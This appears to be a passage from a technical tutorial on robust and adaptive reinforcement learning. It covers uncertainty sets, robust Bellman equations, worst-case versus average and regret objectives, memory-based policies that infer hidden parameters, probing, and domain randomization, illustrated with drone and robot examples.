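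Some papers use D(p‖q) instead. In the example this lowers the worst value only from 79.3 to 78.0, but *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the order of the arguments affects which outcomes can disappear. With D(q‖p), nature can remove an outcome of nominal probability p₀ once the radius reaches −ln(1 − p₀). This threshold is 2.3 for the successful outcome, and above it the set contains a model in which the action never succeeds. Nature can make an outcome rare but not impossible with D(p‖q), however large the radius.

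Uncertainty-set radii measured with different distances are not comparable, and neither are theorems about those sets. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) stresses that differently shaped sets pose fundamentally different problems, so a result on how much data one set requires may not apply to another.

### Independent choices and the robust Bellman equation

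When the state is visible and the model is known, planning rests on the *Bellman equation*. Let v(s) be the best expected return from state s. Then

v(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The best return from here is the reward now plus the discounted best return from wherever the action leads. The robust version lets nature choose the distribution of the next state:

v(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

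U(s, a) is the set of distributions nature may use when the agent takes action a in state s. The equation is correct if nature's choice from each U(s, a) does not restrict its choices for other state-action pairs, a property called *(s, a)-rectangularity*. The name comes from rectangles, where the value of one coordinate does not limit the other.

Independence matters because it turns nature's side of the game into an ordinary Markov decision process. For a fixed policy, nature chooses a distribution in each state and receives the agent's loss as its reward. This problem is easy because nature can choose the best distribution for each state separately. If one parameter, such as mass, links the states, the state-by-state minimum may combine a heavy drone in one state with a light drone in another. No model in the set behaves like that, so the equation gives only a lower bound on the robust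 value.

To solve the equation, a computer starts from any guess for v and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce the error a hundredfold. For a KL ball, the computer finds each minimum in a sweep by searching over one temperature.

Suppose a drone earns 1 point for each step it starts over its pad. Holding position keeps it there with nominal probability 0.9, and the run ends if it drifts off. With a discount factor of 0.99, the nominal value solves v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × v, which gives 9.2. With a KL radius of 0.05, the worst-case probability of staying is 0.793 and the value is 4.7. Lowering the one-step probability by 11 percentage points roughly halves the return because the lower probability applies at every step.

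If the uncertainty set has no structure, computing the worst case is NP-hard even for a single given policy, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is NP-hard too. Grand-Clément's proof uses a system with no decisions. The agent earns 1 point whenever it is in a home state, and nature chooses the transitions along the edges of a graph, under the constraint that the probabilities into each state also sum to one. The return is lowest when the agent stays away from home as long as possible, which at best means a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning. The worst-case return therefore reveals whether the graph contains such a tour, called a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding this is NP-hard.

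A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, lets nature choose independently in each state but links its choices across the actions within a state. The robust Bellman equation still works, with the agent choosing a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right answer for every reward, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set's convex hull is s-rectangular. Other structures need other methods, including *r-rectangular* sets, where nature picks a small number of factors that all the transitions share.

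### What independence costs

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much the type of rectangularity matters. From a start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the system then returns to the start. The designer does not know which action is good, so the uncertainty set contains two models. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the good action would earn 4.74.

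Under s-rectangularity, the set is unchanged. An agent that chooses between the two actions by coin flip reaches the good state half the time under either model and earns 2.37. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, nature chooses the result of each action separately, so it can send both to the bad state, and every policy has a robust value of 0. The (s, a)-rectangular set cannot represent the designer's knowledge that one of the two actions always works.

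A second drawback arises when the sets come from data, because they must be larger to contain the truth for every state-action pair at once. Suppose a problem has 100 state-action pairs with two outcomes each, and the designer has observed each pair 38 times. By the usual large-sample approximation, a KL radius of 0.05 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for one pair. The chance that all 100 intervals contain the true probabilities is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires a radius of about 0.16, which lowers the worst-case value of every action in the earlier example from 79 to about 70.

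A single confidence region for all 100 pairs is much tighter, because it limits the sum of the divergences to about 1.6, whereas the 100 separate balls allow a total of about 16. If nature spreads the smaller budget evenly, each action is worth about 84. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this kind of shared budget as its example of a set that is not rectangular, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that regions from maximum-likelihood estimates are not rectangular either. A Bellman-type equation typically fails for these sets, so a designer has to choose between a set that describes the evidence well and one that a computer can handle.

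### Fixed or changing, and who moves first

The robust value is never higher when the model can change at every step than when it stays fixed, because the worst case is then taken over more possibilities.

In a fully observed problem with an (s, a)-rectangular set, the optimal worst-case value is the same whether nature must keep one distribution for each state-action pair or can choose a new one at each visit. Iyengar proved this in 2005. Under such a set, the agent has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Against that policy, nature faces the same situation every time the system returns to a state, so a distribution that was worst on the first visit is still worst on later visits.

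Both conditions matter. In Grand-Clément's two-action example, the state is visible and the set is s-rectangular, but the set contains only two separate models. If nature must commit to one, the agent can choose its first action by coin flip, see which state it reaches, and then repeat the action or switch. That policy earns 4.29, compared with 2.37 when nature may swap the actions each round. The difference disappears if the set also contains every mixture of the two models, because nature can then commit to a mixture in which both actions succeed half the time, leaving the agent nothing to learn.

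A non-rectangular set can make the difference even larger. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and no decisions, and the agent earns 1 point for each step in which the state does not change. One model always moves to the first state, the other always moves to the second, and the set contains all mixtures of the two. If nature can alternate between the two models, the state changes at every step and the return is 0. If it must commit to one mixture, the worst-case return is about 5 for γ = 0.9.

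Hiding part of the state breaks the equality even for (s, a)-rectangular sets. The agent now has to use memory, so it may act differently on two visits to the same hidden state, and nature can gain by adapting to what has happened so far. Bovy and colleagues constructed a short problem that shows the effect. Nature chooses two numbers p and q between 0.1 and 0.9, and a run reaches one of three situations before the agent chooses action a or b:

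- With probability 0.45 the agent sees signal 1 and p applies. With probability p only action a pays, and it pays 200; otherwise only b pays, and it pays 100.
- With probability 0.05 the agent also sees signal 1, but q applies. With probability q only b pays, and it pays 200; otherwise only a pays, and it pays 100.
- With probability 0.5 the agent sees signal 2, and q applies in the same way.

Under fixed uncertainty, the best policy plays a with probability 1/3 after signal 1 and 0.7 after signal 2. With this policy, p has no effect on the return. Reducing q lowers the return after signal 1 and raises it by the same amount after signal 2. Nature must use the same q after both signals, so the agent's return is 66.67 whatever nature picks.

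Under changing uncertainty nature can wait for the signal, then use q = 0.1 after signal 1 and q = 0.9 after signal 2. The best reply is to play a with probability 2/3 after signal 2, which makes q irrelevant there, and the value is 65.5. Evaluating each policy under both assumptions gives:

| Policy | Robust value, fixed uncertainty | Robust value, changing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for fixed uncertainty | 66.7 | 62.7 |
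| Optimal for changing uncertainty | 65.5 | 65.5 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the uncertainty changes loses 1.2 points but still has a valid guarantee. If the designer wrongly assumes that it is fixed, the guarantee is 66.7 but the policy can earn as little as 62.7.

Some uncertainty falls between fixed and changing. Bovy and colleagues describe a delivery drone in a city that is still deciding where to put the monitors for its no-fly zones. The chance of detection can change until the monitors are in place, and is fixed after that. In a longer version of their problem, each of nature's choices becomes fixed only when it might have affected the run. The value is then 71.9, compared with 74.0 for fixed uncertainty and 70.8 for changing uncertainty.

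A separate question is the order of play within a step, meaning whether nature sees the agent's action before it chooses. Bovy and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision in which the state is visible. Action a pays 300 with probability p and action b pays 300 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it sets p to 0.1 after a and to 0.9 after b, so the agent earns 30 on average whatever it does. If nature chooses first, the agent can pick a or b with equal probability and earn 150 on average.

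The gap comes entirely from randomising. A policy that always plays action a earns 30 in both cases, since nature knows the policy and can predict the action. For a deterministic controller, the order of play makes no difference as long as nature sees everything the controller sees.

Order of play and rectangularity are closely related. When the state is visible and uncertainty is changing, Grand-Clément proves that letting nature see the action is equivalent to using an (s, a)-rectangular set, and letting it see only the state is equivalent to using an s-rectangular set. The agent in the last example would also earn 30 if p were a separate number for each action.

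Physical considerations usually settle both questions. Wind changes over time, unlike the bent blade, so it should be modeled as changing uncertainty. Nature's choice should not depend on the drone's action in this case, because wind does not respond to the drone's commands as an opposing pilot would. If a designer models the blade as changing uncertainty over a rectangular set, the optimal policy for a visible state gains nothing by learning about the damage, because under that model what the drone learned a second ago may no longer be true.

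Published algorithms do not always make their assumptions about uncertainty clear. Bovy and colleagues classified six methods for robust POMDPs and found that four assume the model can change and the agent moves first, while two assume the model is fixed and nature moves first. One of the four defines its problem with a fixed model but solves it as if the model could change.

### Average, CVaR, worst case or regret

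After choosing the set of models, the designer needs a rule for comparing policies whose returns differ from model to model. Suppose there are three equally likely models and four candidate policies.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | CVaR at 60% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 10 | **70** | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 |
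| C | 70 | 70 | 40 | 60 | **53** | 40 | **30** |
| D | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Policy A has the highest *average* return, and B has the highest worst-case return. *Regret* is the gap between a policy's return on a model and the best return any candidate achieves on that model. The best returns on the three models are 100, 100 and 60, so C has regrets of 30, 30 and 20. The *minimax regret* policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret, which is C.

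*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction of cases. At 60 per cent, it includes all of a policy's worst model (33.3 per cent of the weight) and part of the next worst (26.7 per cent). For C that is (0.333 × 40 + 0.267 × 70)/0.6 = 53. As the fraction increases, CVaR moves gradually from the worst-case return to the average return. B has the highest CVaR at fractions below 50 per cent, C between 50 and 67 per cent, and A above that. The designer also has to decide whether the cases are models or individual runs. CVaR over models measures the risk of having a bad machine, while CVaR over runs also includes bad luck on a good machine.

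The main argument for the worst case is that it needs no probabilities. For damage like the bent blade, the designer might have to invent them. The worst case also gives a guarantee. If the set comes from data and contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, the true machine earns at least the computed robust value with at least that probability. This is valuable when a bad outcome is a crash, because high returns on other machines do not make up for the loss of one. With a visible state and a rectangular set, the worst case is also one of the few objectives a computer can optimise exactly.

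The main argument against choosing by the worst case is that the choice then depends only on the worst model. In the table, B scores 50 points lower than A on each of two models and 40 points higher on model 3. A has the highest average if the probability of model 3 is below 1/2, C if it is between 1/2 and 2/3, B if it is between 2/3 and 5/6, and D if it is above 5/6. Choosing by the worst case thus amounts to believing that the most unfavourable model is the most likely one. If the designer included model 3 only as a precaution, 50 points on each of the other two models is a large loss.

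Optimising only for the worst case also ignores improvements on other models. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models, where one policy returns 1 on both and another returns 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Both policies are optimal for the worst case, so an optimiser may return either, although the second is at least as good on every model. The remedy is to choose, among the policies with the best worst case, the one with the highest total return across the models.

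If the set includes a drone that barely responds to commands, that drone determines the worst-case return. Regret on that drone is small because no policy does much better, so minimax regret gives weight to the models where the choice of policy matters. To compute regret, the designer needs the best achievable return on every model, which means solving a separate control problem for each one. The policy that minimax regret selects can also depend on a policy that nobody would use. If D's return on model 3 were 100 instead of 60, the largest regrets of A, B and C would be 90, 50 and 60, and minimax regret would switch from C to B.

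Optimizing for the worst case is better when the designer has firm bounds on the uncertainty, considers every model in the set plausible, and cannot recover from a failure. When the designer has a reliable distribution over models and can tolerate failures, optimizing the average or CVaR sacrifices less performance. Minimax regret is suitable when the designer has no probabilities for the models and some models are much harder than others.

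### Sets drawn too wide or too narrow

The drone's nominal probability of staying over its pad is 0.9, and the larger the radius of the uncertainty set, the further nature can lower it.

| KL radius | Worst probability of staying | Robust value of holding position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.0 |

Suppose the drone can also land immediately for a guaranteed 4 points. The robust policy holds position if the set's radius is 0.05 or less, and lands immediately if it is 0.2. If the true probability is 0.9, the drone loses more than half of its possible return by using the wider set, and the policy looks as though it has not learned the task.

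If the uncertainty set is too narrow, the computed guarantee can instead be too high. With a radius of 0.05 and a true probability of 0.67, the policy holds position with a guarantee of 4.7 but earns 3.0, less than it would have earned by landing.

An uncertainty set that is too wide is easier to detect than one that is too narrow. The designer can compare the robust policy with the nominal controller on the nominal model to see how much the extra caution reduces performance. If the set is too narrow, tests on models drawn from it will miss the problem, because the policy performs as promised on all of them. Only tests on models from outside the set, or on the real machine, can detect the error.

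A larger radius does not help when the uncertainty set leaves out a kind of failure. Suppose the designer has widened the interval for thrust loss from 40 to 60 per cent, but the real problem is a sensor that freezes. The wider interval makes the policy more cautious about thrust but does not protect against a frozen sensor. When the results on the real machine fall short of the guarantee, the designer should look for a missing parameter before increasing the radius.

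## Giving the policy memory to infer what it cannot see

A policy with memory can use flight data to learn about a constant fault, such as the drone's bent blade. When the uncertainty is fixed, sometimes only a controller with memory can work on the whole uncertainty set.

### An unknown parameter is a hidden state

If a machine follows x′ = f(x, u, θ), where the parameter θ is unknown but constant, we can add θ to the state with the rule θ′ = θ. The sensors measure x but not θ, so the problem is a POMDP even if every sensor is perfect. Bayes' rule updates the belief over θ by comparing each new x with the prediction under each value of θ.

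Eschmann and colleagues call this a Bayes-adaptive POMDP. They show that the best command can depend on every earlier observation and command, because any past command and the response to it may carry information about θ. A robust POMDP with fixed uncertainty has no prior distribution over θ, but past commands and observations provide the same evidence about it.

### A command of unknown direction

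In the system x′ = 2x + bu, the state x doubles at every step when the command u is zero. The designer knows that b is either +1 or −1 but not which, and so does not know which way the command pushes x. The controller measures x exactly.

A linear rule without memory, u = −Kx, gives x′ = (2 − bK)x, which is stable if 2 − bK lies between −1 and 1. This requires K between 1 and 3 when b = +1 and between −3 and −1 when b = −1, so no single K stabilizes the system for both values of b.

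Memory does not help if the rule stays linear with constant coefficients. The closed loop then has the characteristic polynomial (z − 2)d(z) + b n(z), where d and n describe the controller and the leading coefficient is 1. If the loop is stable, all the roots have magnitude below 1, so the polynomial is positive at z = 2. Its value there is b n(2), which cannot be positive for both signs of b.

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and contrasts it with x′ = ax + u, where a is 1.1 or −1.1. No memoryless gain stabilises both versions of this system either, but setting u to −0.21 times the previous position does. Without control, one step takes x to opposite sides of zero in the two versions, but two steps multiply it by a² = 1.21 in both, so a command based on the previous position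 suits both.

When the sign of b is unknown, the controller has to use a nonlinear rule, such as one that compares the last response with the last command. Starting at x = 1, it sends a test input of 0.1. The position becomes 2.1 if b is +1 and 1.9 if b is −1, so the controller can infer b. The command −2bx then brings x to zero at the next step.

### Choosing the size of the test

Suppose the starting position is known but later readings have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After a test input of 0.1, the two possible positions lie 0.1 on either side of 2.0. The controller judges the sign by which side of 2.0 the reading falls on, and it is wrong 16 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, x goes to about 8 instead of 0.

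| Test input | Chance of wrong sign | Mean squared position after step 1 | Mean squared position after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 4.01 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 4.04 | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.02% | 4.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 4.25 | 0.04 |

A larger test input raises the immediate cost, because it may push x to 2.5 instead of 2.1, but it lowers the cost at the next step by far more. The total cost over both steps is lowest for a test input of about 0.35.

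The controller can do better still by using its belief about the sign of b instead of a yes-or-no judgement. If the two signs are equally likely at first, the log-odds of b = +1 after a reading y are 2u(y − 2x)/σ², where σ is the noise. A reading of 2.05 after a test of 0.1 gives log-odds of 1, or a 73 per cent probability that b = +1. If the controller then acts as if b were certainly +1, it sends about −4.1, and the expected squared position is 16.8, the same as if it sent nothing. The best command given the belief is about −2.0, which lowers the expected squared position to 12.6 and is also a much larger test of the sign than the first command.

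Control engineers call this combination of caution and probing *dual control*. Murray and Palladino (2018), in *A model for system uncertainty in reinforcement learning*, describe it as treating uncertainty as a state variable. Solving the problem exactly is generally intractable because the controller would have to plan over every belief it might hold later. Most of the methods below therefore approximate the inference and leave out the planning.

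### When the parameter can change

If nature can choose b at every step after seeing the command, it can always make the command push x further from zero, so |x| at least doubles every step, whatever the controller does. Choosing b by coin flip is almost as bad, since the expected square of 2x ± u is 4x² + u², which is smallest at u = 0, where it is still four times x². Past data don't help predict the next b, so memory is useless, and no controller can guarantee stability.

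A single change during the run is harder to analyse. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) gives a controller for systems whose input has an unknown sign. In the notation of the example, the controller sums u(x′ − 2x) over all past steps, assumes that b is +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise, and applies the gain for that sign. No linear feedback can stabilise a double integrator (a mass pushed without friction) for both signs, but this controller does. It also guarantees a bound on how much disturbances can affect the errors. Starting at rest one unit from the target, the guaranteed worst-case cost is about 75, compared with 6 if the sign is known.

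With the same rule, a controller can commit to a sign too early. Suppose x starts at 1 and b is +1. The controller sends −2, x goes to zero and the sum becomes 4. Then b flips to −1 and a disturbance moves x to 0.1. The controller still uses the old sign, so x grows to 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4 before the new evidence outweighs the old. If the run had started at x = 10, the old evidence would have been 100 times stronger and x would have passed 100. In Rantzer's simulation of the double integrator, the controller also adapts more slowly after a change of sign than at the start.

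One remedy is to include the possibility of change in the belief update. If the controller assumes a 1 per cent chance of a flip at each step, its confidence before a new reading never exceeds 99 per cent, and one clearly contradictory reading is enough to reverse the belief. The drawback is that when the machine is at rest, the commands are close to zero and provide no evidence, so the belief drifts back towards 50 per cent. Its distance from 50 per cent halves every 34 steps, which is 0.7 seconds at 50 steps a second.

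### Stacked observations

The simplest form of memory is a list of the last H observations and commands, which the policy receives as one long input. The list has to include the commands because the policy can infer little from a response without the command that caused it.

Fujinami and colleagues train linear policies of this kind with the following loop, using past positions only.

1. Draw a set of models from the distribution of parameters, and start with H = 1 and all gains at zero.
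2. Lower the average cost over the models by policy gradient while raising the discount factor in stages, the approach that Zhang and colleagues also use to find a stabilising controller.
3. If the discount factor stalls before it reaches 1, increase H by one and start again.

In a test on ten pendulums with masses and lengths from 0.5 to 5, training succeeded once the policy could use five positions, sampled 0.01 seconds apart. No algorithm can decide in general how much memory a set of three or more linear systems needs, so the right history length is hard to find. More flexible memory can also be harder to train. On a system whose state coefficient is either 2 or −2, a policy with a five-step history reached a cost of 5.1, while a general linear controller with its own internal memory trained unstably and reached 21.8.

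A neural network that reads the list can also multiply and compare its entries, so it can solve the unknown-sign problem. It fails when the list no longer contains evidence of the sign. Once x reaches zero, the commands are zero too, and after H steps the list contains only zeros. When the next disturbance arrives, the policy has no more information about the sign than it had at the start.

*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in robots that learn from demonstrations. A policy with a short history can repeat the same failing motion indefinitely because it has no record of its previous attempts. Earlier researchers had warned that simply lengthening the history makes such policies brittle, but the problem was less severe in the paper's experiments. Training one policy at several history lengths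 together reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A *recurrent network* keeps a fixed-size list of numbers h, its hidden state, and updates it at each step from the old h, the new observation and the last command. Training resets h at the start of each run, draws a new model, and adjusts the weights of both the update rule and the policy. The hidden state can hold a running sum such as Rantzer's, so it can retain evidence for more than H steps. However, the network must learn a useful summary during training.

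Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning on many quadrotors, but saw no sign of convergence. They succeeded with a teacher-student method, and their final policy has only 2,084 weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers. A linear formula can predict a simulated quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio from those 16 numbers with an R² of 0.949, although they did not train the network to estimate it. They trained the policy on five-second runs, but it flew for minutes without losing its ability to adapt.

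The policy can also behave badly when its inputs differ from those in training. It appears to estimate motor strength largely from changes in measured velocity. When Eschmann and colleagues delayed the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, the drones began to oscillate vertically. Delays also degrade memoryless policies, but a policy with memory can form a wrong estimate of the system it controls and keep acting on it.

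A *transformer* stores past steps and computes weighted averages over them, with weights that depend on the current step. Estimating a parameter requires something close to such an average, and old evidence stays available as long as it is within the window of stored steps. Longer windows take more computation, and ten seconds at 50 steps a second means storing 500 steps. *RoboTTT* (2026) avoids this growth in computation by updating part of the network's weights during the run, which extends the usable history to 8,000 steps without slowing the policy down. With a long history, real inputs can also differ from training inputs in more ways, and *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) describes adding noise to the stored history during training as a common protection.

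The expected return of either kind of network can't be calculated exactly. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) note in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* that recurrent policies can only be evaluated by simulation, whereas the value of a finite-state controller on a known finite model can be calculated exactly.

### Estimating the parameter explicitly

Instead of leaving the summary to a network, the designer can estimate θ. In the system x′ = 2x + bu + w, where b can be any number and w is noise of size σ, the least-squares estimate after several steps is

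b̂ = Σ u(x′ − 2x) ÷ Σ u²

and its standard error is σ/√(Σu²). Accuracy depends on the total of the squared commands, so ten commands of 0.1 are worth no more than one of 0.32.

Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, combine such an estimate with worst-case planning. Their controller repeats four steps:

1. Estimate θ by least squares, and compute a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability.
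2. For each candidate sequence of actions, predict an interval that contains the state for every θ in the region and every allowed disturbance.
3. Score each sequence by the lowest reward in its intervals, and choose the best.
4. Apply the first action, record the response and start again.

The uncertainty set shrinks as data arrive, so the controller becomes less cautious during the run. The computed score is a lower bound on what the true system will earn if θ is in the region. The guarantee also requires the designer to know the form of the equations and limits on the disturbances. If the equations are wrong, the estimator still fits its parameters to the data. Leurent and colleagues therefore describe a version that keeps several model structures and rejects those inconsistent with the data. Rantzer's rule always selects one of its listed models, even when none fits.

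Another version trains a policy that takes θ as an input, and a network that estimates θ from recent data. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) contrasts such explicit estimates with implicit ones, in which the network produces a short list of numbers with no assigned physical meaning. Explicit estimates are easier to check, but implicit ones avoid the need to estimate quantities that the data cannot separate. For example, a hovering drone that needs extra thrust may be heavy or have weak motors. Its flight data mainly determine the ratio of thrust to weight, which is also most of what the controller needs.

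### A teacher that sees the parameters

Teacher-student training uses the true parameters, which are available in a simulator. Kumar and colleagues developed a widely used version, *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), for legged robots. *RAIWAY* (2026) summarises RMA as a two-stage pipeline.

1. The simulator draws θ for each run. A small network compresses θ into a short vector z, and the policy receives z with the current observation. Reinforcement learning trains both.
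2. A second network reads recent observations and commands and learns to predict z. On the real machine, where θ is unavailable, this prediction replaces z.

Later versions train the student differently. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), the student is a recurrent network that minimises the sum of the squared errors in the command and in z. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the student reads 100 past observations, imitates the teacher, and then continues training with reinforcement learning on its own observations. A variant called regularised online adaptation trains teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for using a z that the student cannot predict.

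Eschmann and colleagues train a separate teacher for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors. Each teacher sees the full state, including the motor speeds, and trains for a million steps, which takes about half an hour on one processor core. The student then trains for 1,000 rounds, with ten flights per quadrotor in each. The teachers fly in the first ten rounds. After that the student flies, and its target at each step is the command the teacher would have given in the same state. If the student learned only from the teachers' flights, it would see few of the states its own mistakes lead to.

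This method is much easier than training a recurrent policy from scratch, because the student gets a correct answer at every step instead of a delayed reward. However, a student cannot copy a decision that depends on information it cannot obtain. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) demonstrate this in *RAIL* on a grid where the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher knows which. The teacher walks straight to the goal. A student that imitated recorded runs of the teacher reached the goal 24 per cent of the time, about as often as picking a corner at random would, and one that learned from the teacher's corrections to its own runs reached it 38 per cent of the time. A student trained by reinforcement learning on its own observations reached it 100 per cent of the time, because it learned to visit the corners in turn.

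They solve this by limiting the teacher in training to information that the student's observations also contain. The teacher then has to learn the tour of the corners, and the student copies it with 100 per cent success. On a task with richer observations, this method succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for reinforcement learning without a teacher. When the reward signal could change the shared representation, the teacher's private information leaked back in, and the student's success on the grid fell to 28 per cent. For a hidden parameter, the student's observations must include past readings. With only the latest reading, the shared information would leave out the parameter, and the policy would be cautious and wouldn't adapt.

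### Why trained policies fail to probe

The unknown-sign system is a simple example of the problem. A teacher that knows b sends −2bx, which is −2 or +2 when x = 1. A student that minimises the squared error learns to send the average of the two commands, which is zero. With a zero command, x doubles whatever b is, so the student gets no information about b and sends zero again. After ten steps x is 1,024, unless a small error in the student's output happens to reveal b.

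Other sensible methods choose the same useless command. A controller that minimises the expected squared position under a 50–50 belief sends zero, as the earlier coin-flip calculation shows. So does one that plans for the worst b without counting on what it will learn, because the worst-case position is 2|x| + |u|. Murray and Palladino study an agent that optimises for its present belief and learns passively, but they assume that it learns how the system responds to every command near its current state, so it would learn b even if it sent zero.

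In principle, a policy with memory can discover probing through reinforcement learning, since a run that includes a test earns a higher return later. But a test has no value until the policy has learned to use the result, and the policy cannot learn to use results it has never seen. *Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in a simulated task where a robot arm had one attempt to strike a puck, with unknown friction and centre of mass, into a goal beyond the arm's reach.

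| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on random properties, no memory | 25.4% |
| The same with stacked observations | 35.4% |
| The same with a recurrent network | 23.3% |
| Stacked observations and a reward for estimating the properties | 34.8% |
| Student imitating a teacher | 23.0% |
| Teacher with an online parameter estimator | 33.7% |
| RMA | 31.0% |
| Separate exploration policy, then the teacher | 90.1% |

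Memory alone added at most ten points, and some policies with memory did worse than the one without. The method in the last row first trains a teacher that knows the puck's properties, then sets a tolerance for each property by measuring how quickly the teacher's success falls as the error in the reported value grows. A second policy is rewarded for moving the puck in ways that let a recurrent estimator meet all the tolerances. At run time, this policy hands over to the teacher once the estimator's uncertainty is low enough, which takes less than 1.2 seconds on average.

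The tolerances matter as much as the separate policy. With the same loose tolerance for every property, success fell to 47 per cent. With the same strict tolerance for every property, the exploration policy met its goal only 8 per cent of the time, because it tried to measure properties that hardly affect the shot. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) reviews methods that design test motions to estimate all parameters as precisely as possible. These methods can have the same problem, but they can still be useful before training, when the machine is available for experiments and there is enough time.

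Not every task needs deliberate probing. A hovering drone tests its motors with the commands it must keep sending to stay in the air, whereas a robot has to touch a puck to learn how it responds.

### Adapting or playing safe

Without memory, the designer must use one cautious policy for the whole uncertainty set. In the earlier one-coordinate LQR example, the robust gain was already the best possible on the weakest machine, so memory cannot raise the robust value and can improve performance on the healthy machine by at most 0.04 per step. In the unknown-sign example, no memoryless linear policy stabilizes every model. To tell which case applies, the designer can compute the best controller for each of several models and run it on the others. If the controllers perform about equally well on each model, memory is not worth the extra difficulty.

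A cautious policy loses more performance when the models differ widely. Eschmann and colleagues point out that in any critical state, a memoryless policy for many quadrotors has to choose the command that saves the weakest of them, even when it is flying an agile one. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a similar loss for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second after training on a moderate range of parameters and 0.27 on a wide one, although a narrow range was worst, at 0.35.

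An adaptive policy can avoid much of this loss in performance. On the same small quadrotor and the same fast figure-eight, Eschmann and colleagues' policy had an error of 19 centimetres, against 17 for a policy trained for that drone alone. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) also uses one network for two different racing drones, but that network has no memory and was slightly slower than policies trained for each drone.

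The advantage shrinks outside the training range. Eschmann and colleagues trained on thrust-to-weight ratios up to 5 and then tried a simulated quadrotor with a ratio of about 12. It stayed stable and followed agile paths, but with a large height error, which disappeared when they capped its thrust at a ratio of 5. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends training runs in which conditions change midway, such as when a payload is added, because a policy trained only with constant parameters has no incentive to keep re-estimating them. However, Eschmann and colleagues held the parameters constant in every run, and their policy still corrected its height when they rested a tool on the drone in flight. *TAM* (2026) notes that the vector inferred in RMA is specific to the policy trained with it, so a different controller usually needs retraining before it can use the vector.

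A cautious policy can score well on varied models without adapting, so a high return does not prove that a policy adapts. The direct test is to disable the memory and measure how much performance drops. If performance does not change, the policy is not using the memory. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), removing the vector that encodes the dynamics lowered a simulated legged robot's success rate by 10.8 percentage points under heavy payloads and 13.6 on slippery ground.

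## Training across a range of models

A policy with memory can only learn to infer a hidden parameter if that parameter varies during training. *Domain randomization* provides this variation by drawing a new model for each training episode, and it trains the policy to maximise the average return over the draws. Roboticists favour it mainly because it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and needs only a few extra lines in the simulator.

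### The algorithm and its objective

1. List the parameters that the designer doesn't know exactly, such as mass, motor strength and sensor delay, and choose a distribution D over them. The usual choice is uniform between two limits.
2. At the start of each run, draw one value for every parameter and set the simulator to those values.
3. Run the current policy to the end without changing them. The policy does not receive the values.
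4. After a batch of runs, estimate the policy gradient from all of them together and update the policy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average return stops rising.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example with one draw per run. The objective is

max over π of E[ J(π, m) ], with m drawn from D

The policy gradient formula stays the same because the probability of drawing a given model does not depend on the policy parameters θ, so it drops out of the gradient along with the system's other probabilities.

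Most algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that predicts the return from each state, and subtract its prediction to make the gradient less noisy. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) points out that under randomization the critic learns the return averaged over the parameters. A run on a weak drone then falls short of the prediction even if every command was right. Giving the critic the true parameters removes this noise. The simulator can supply them, and the critic is not needed once the policy runs on the machine.

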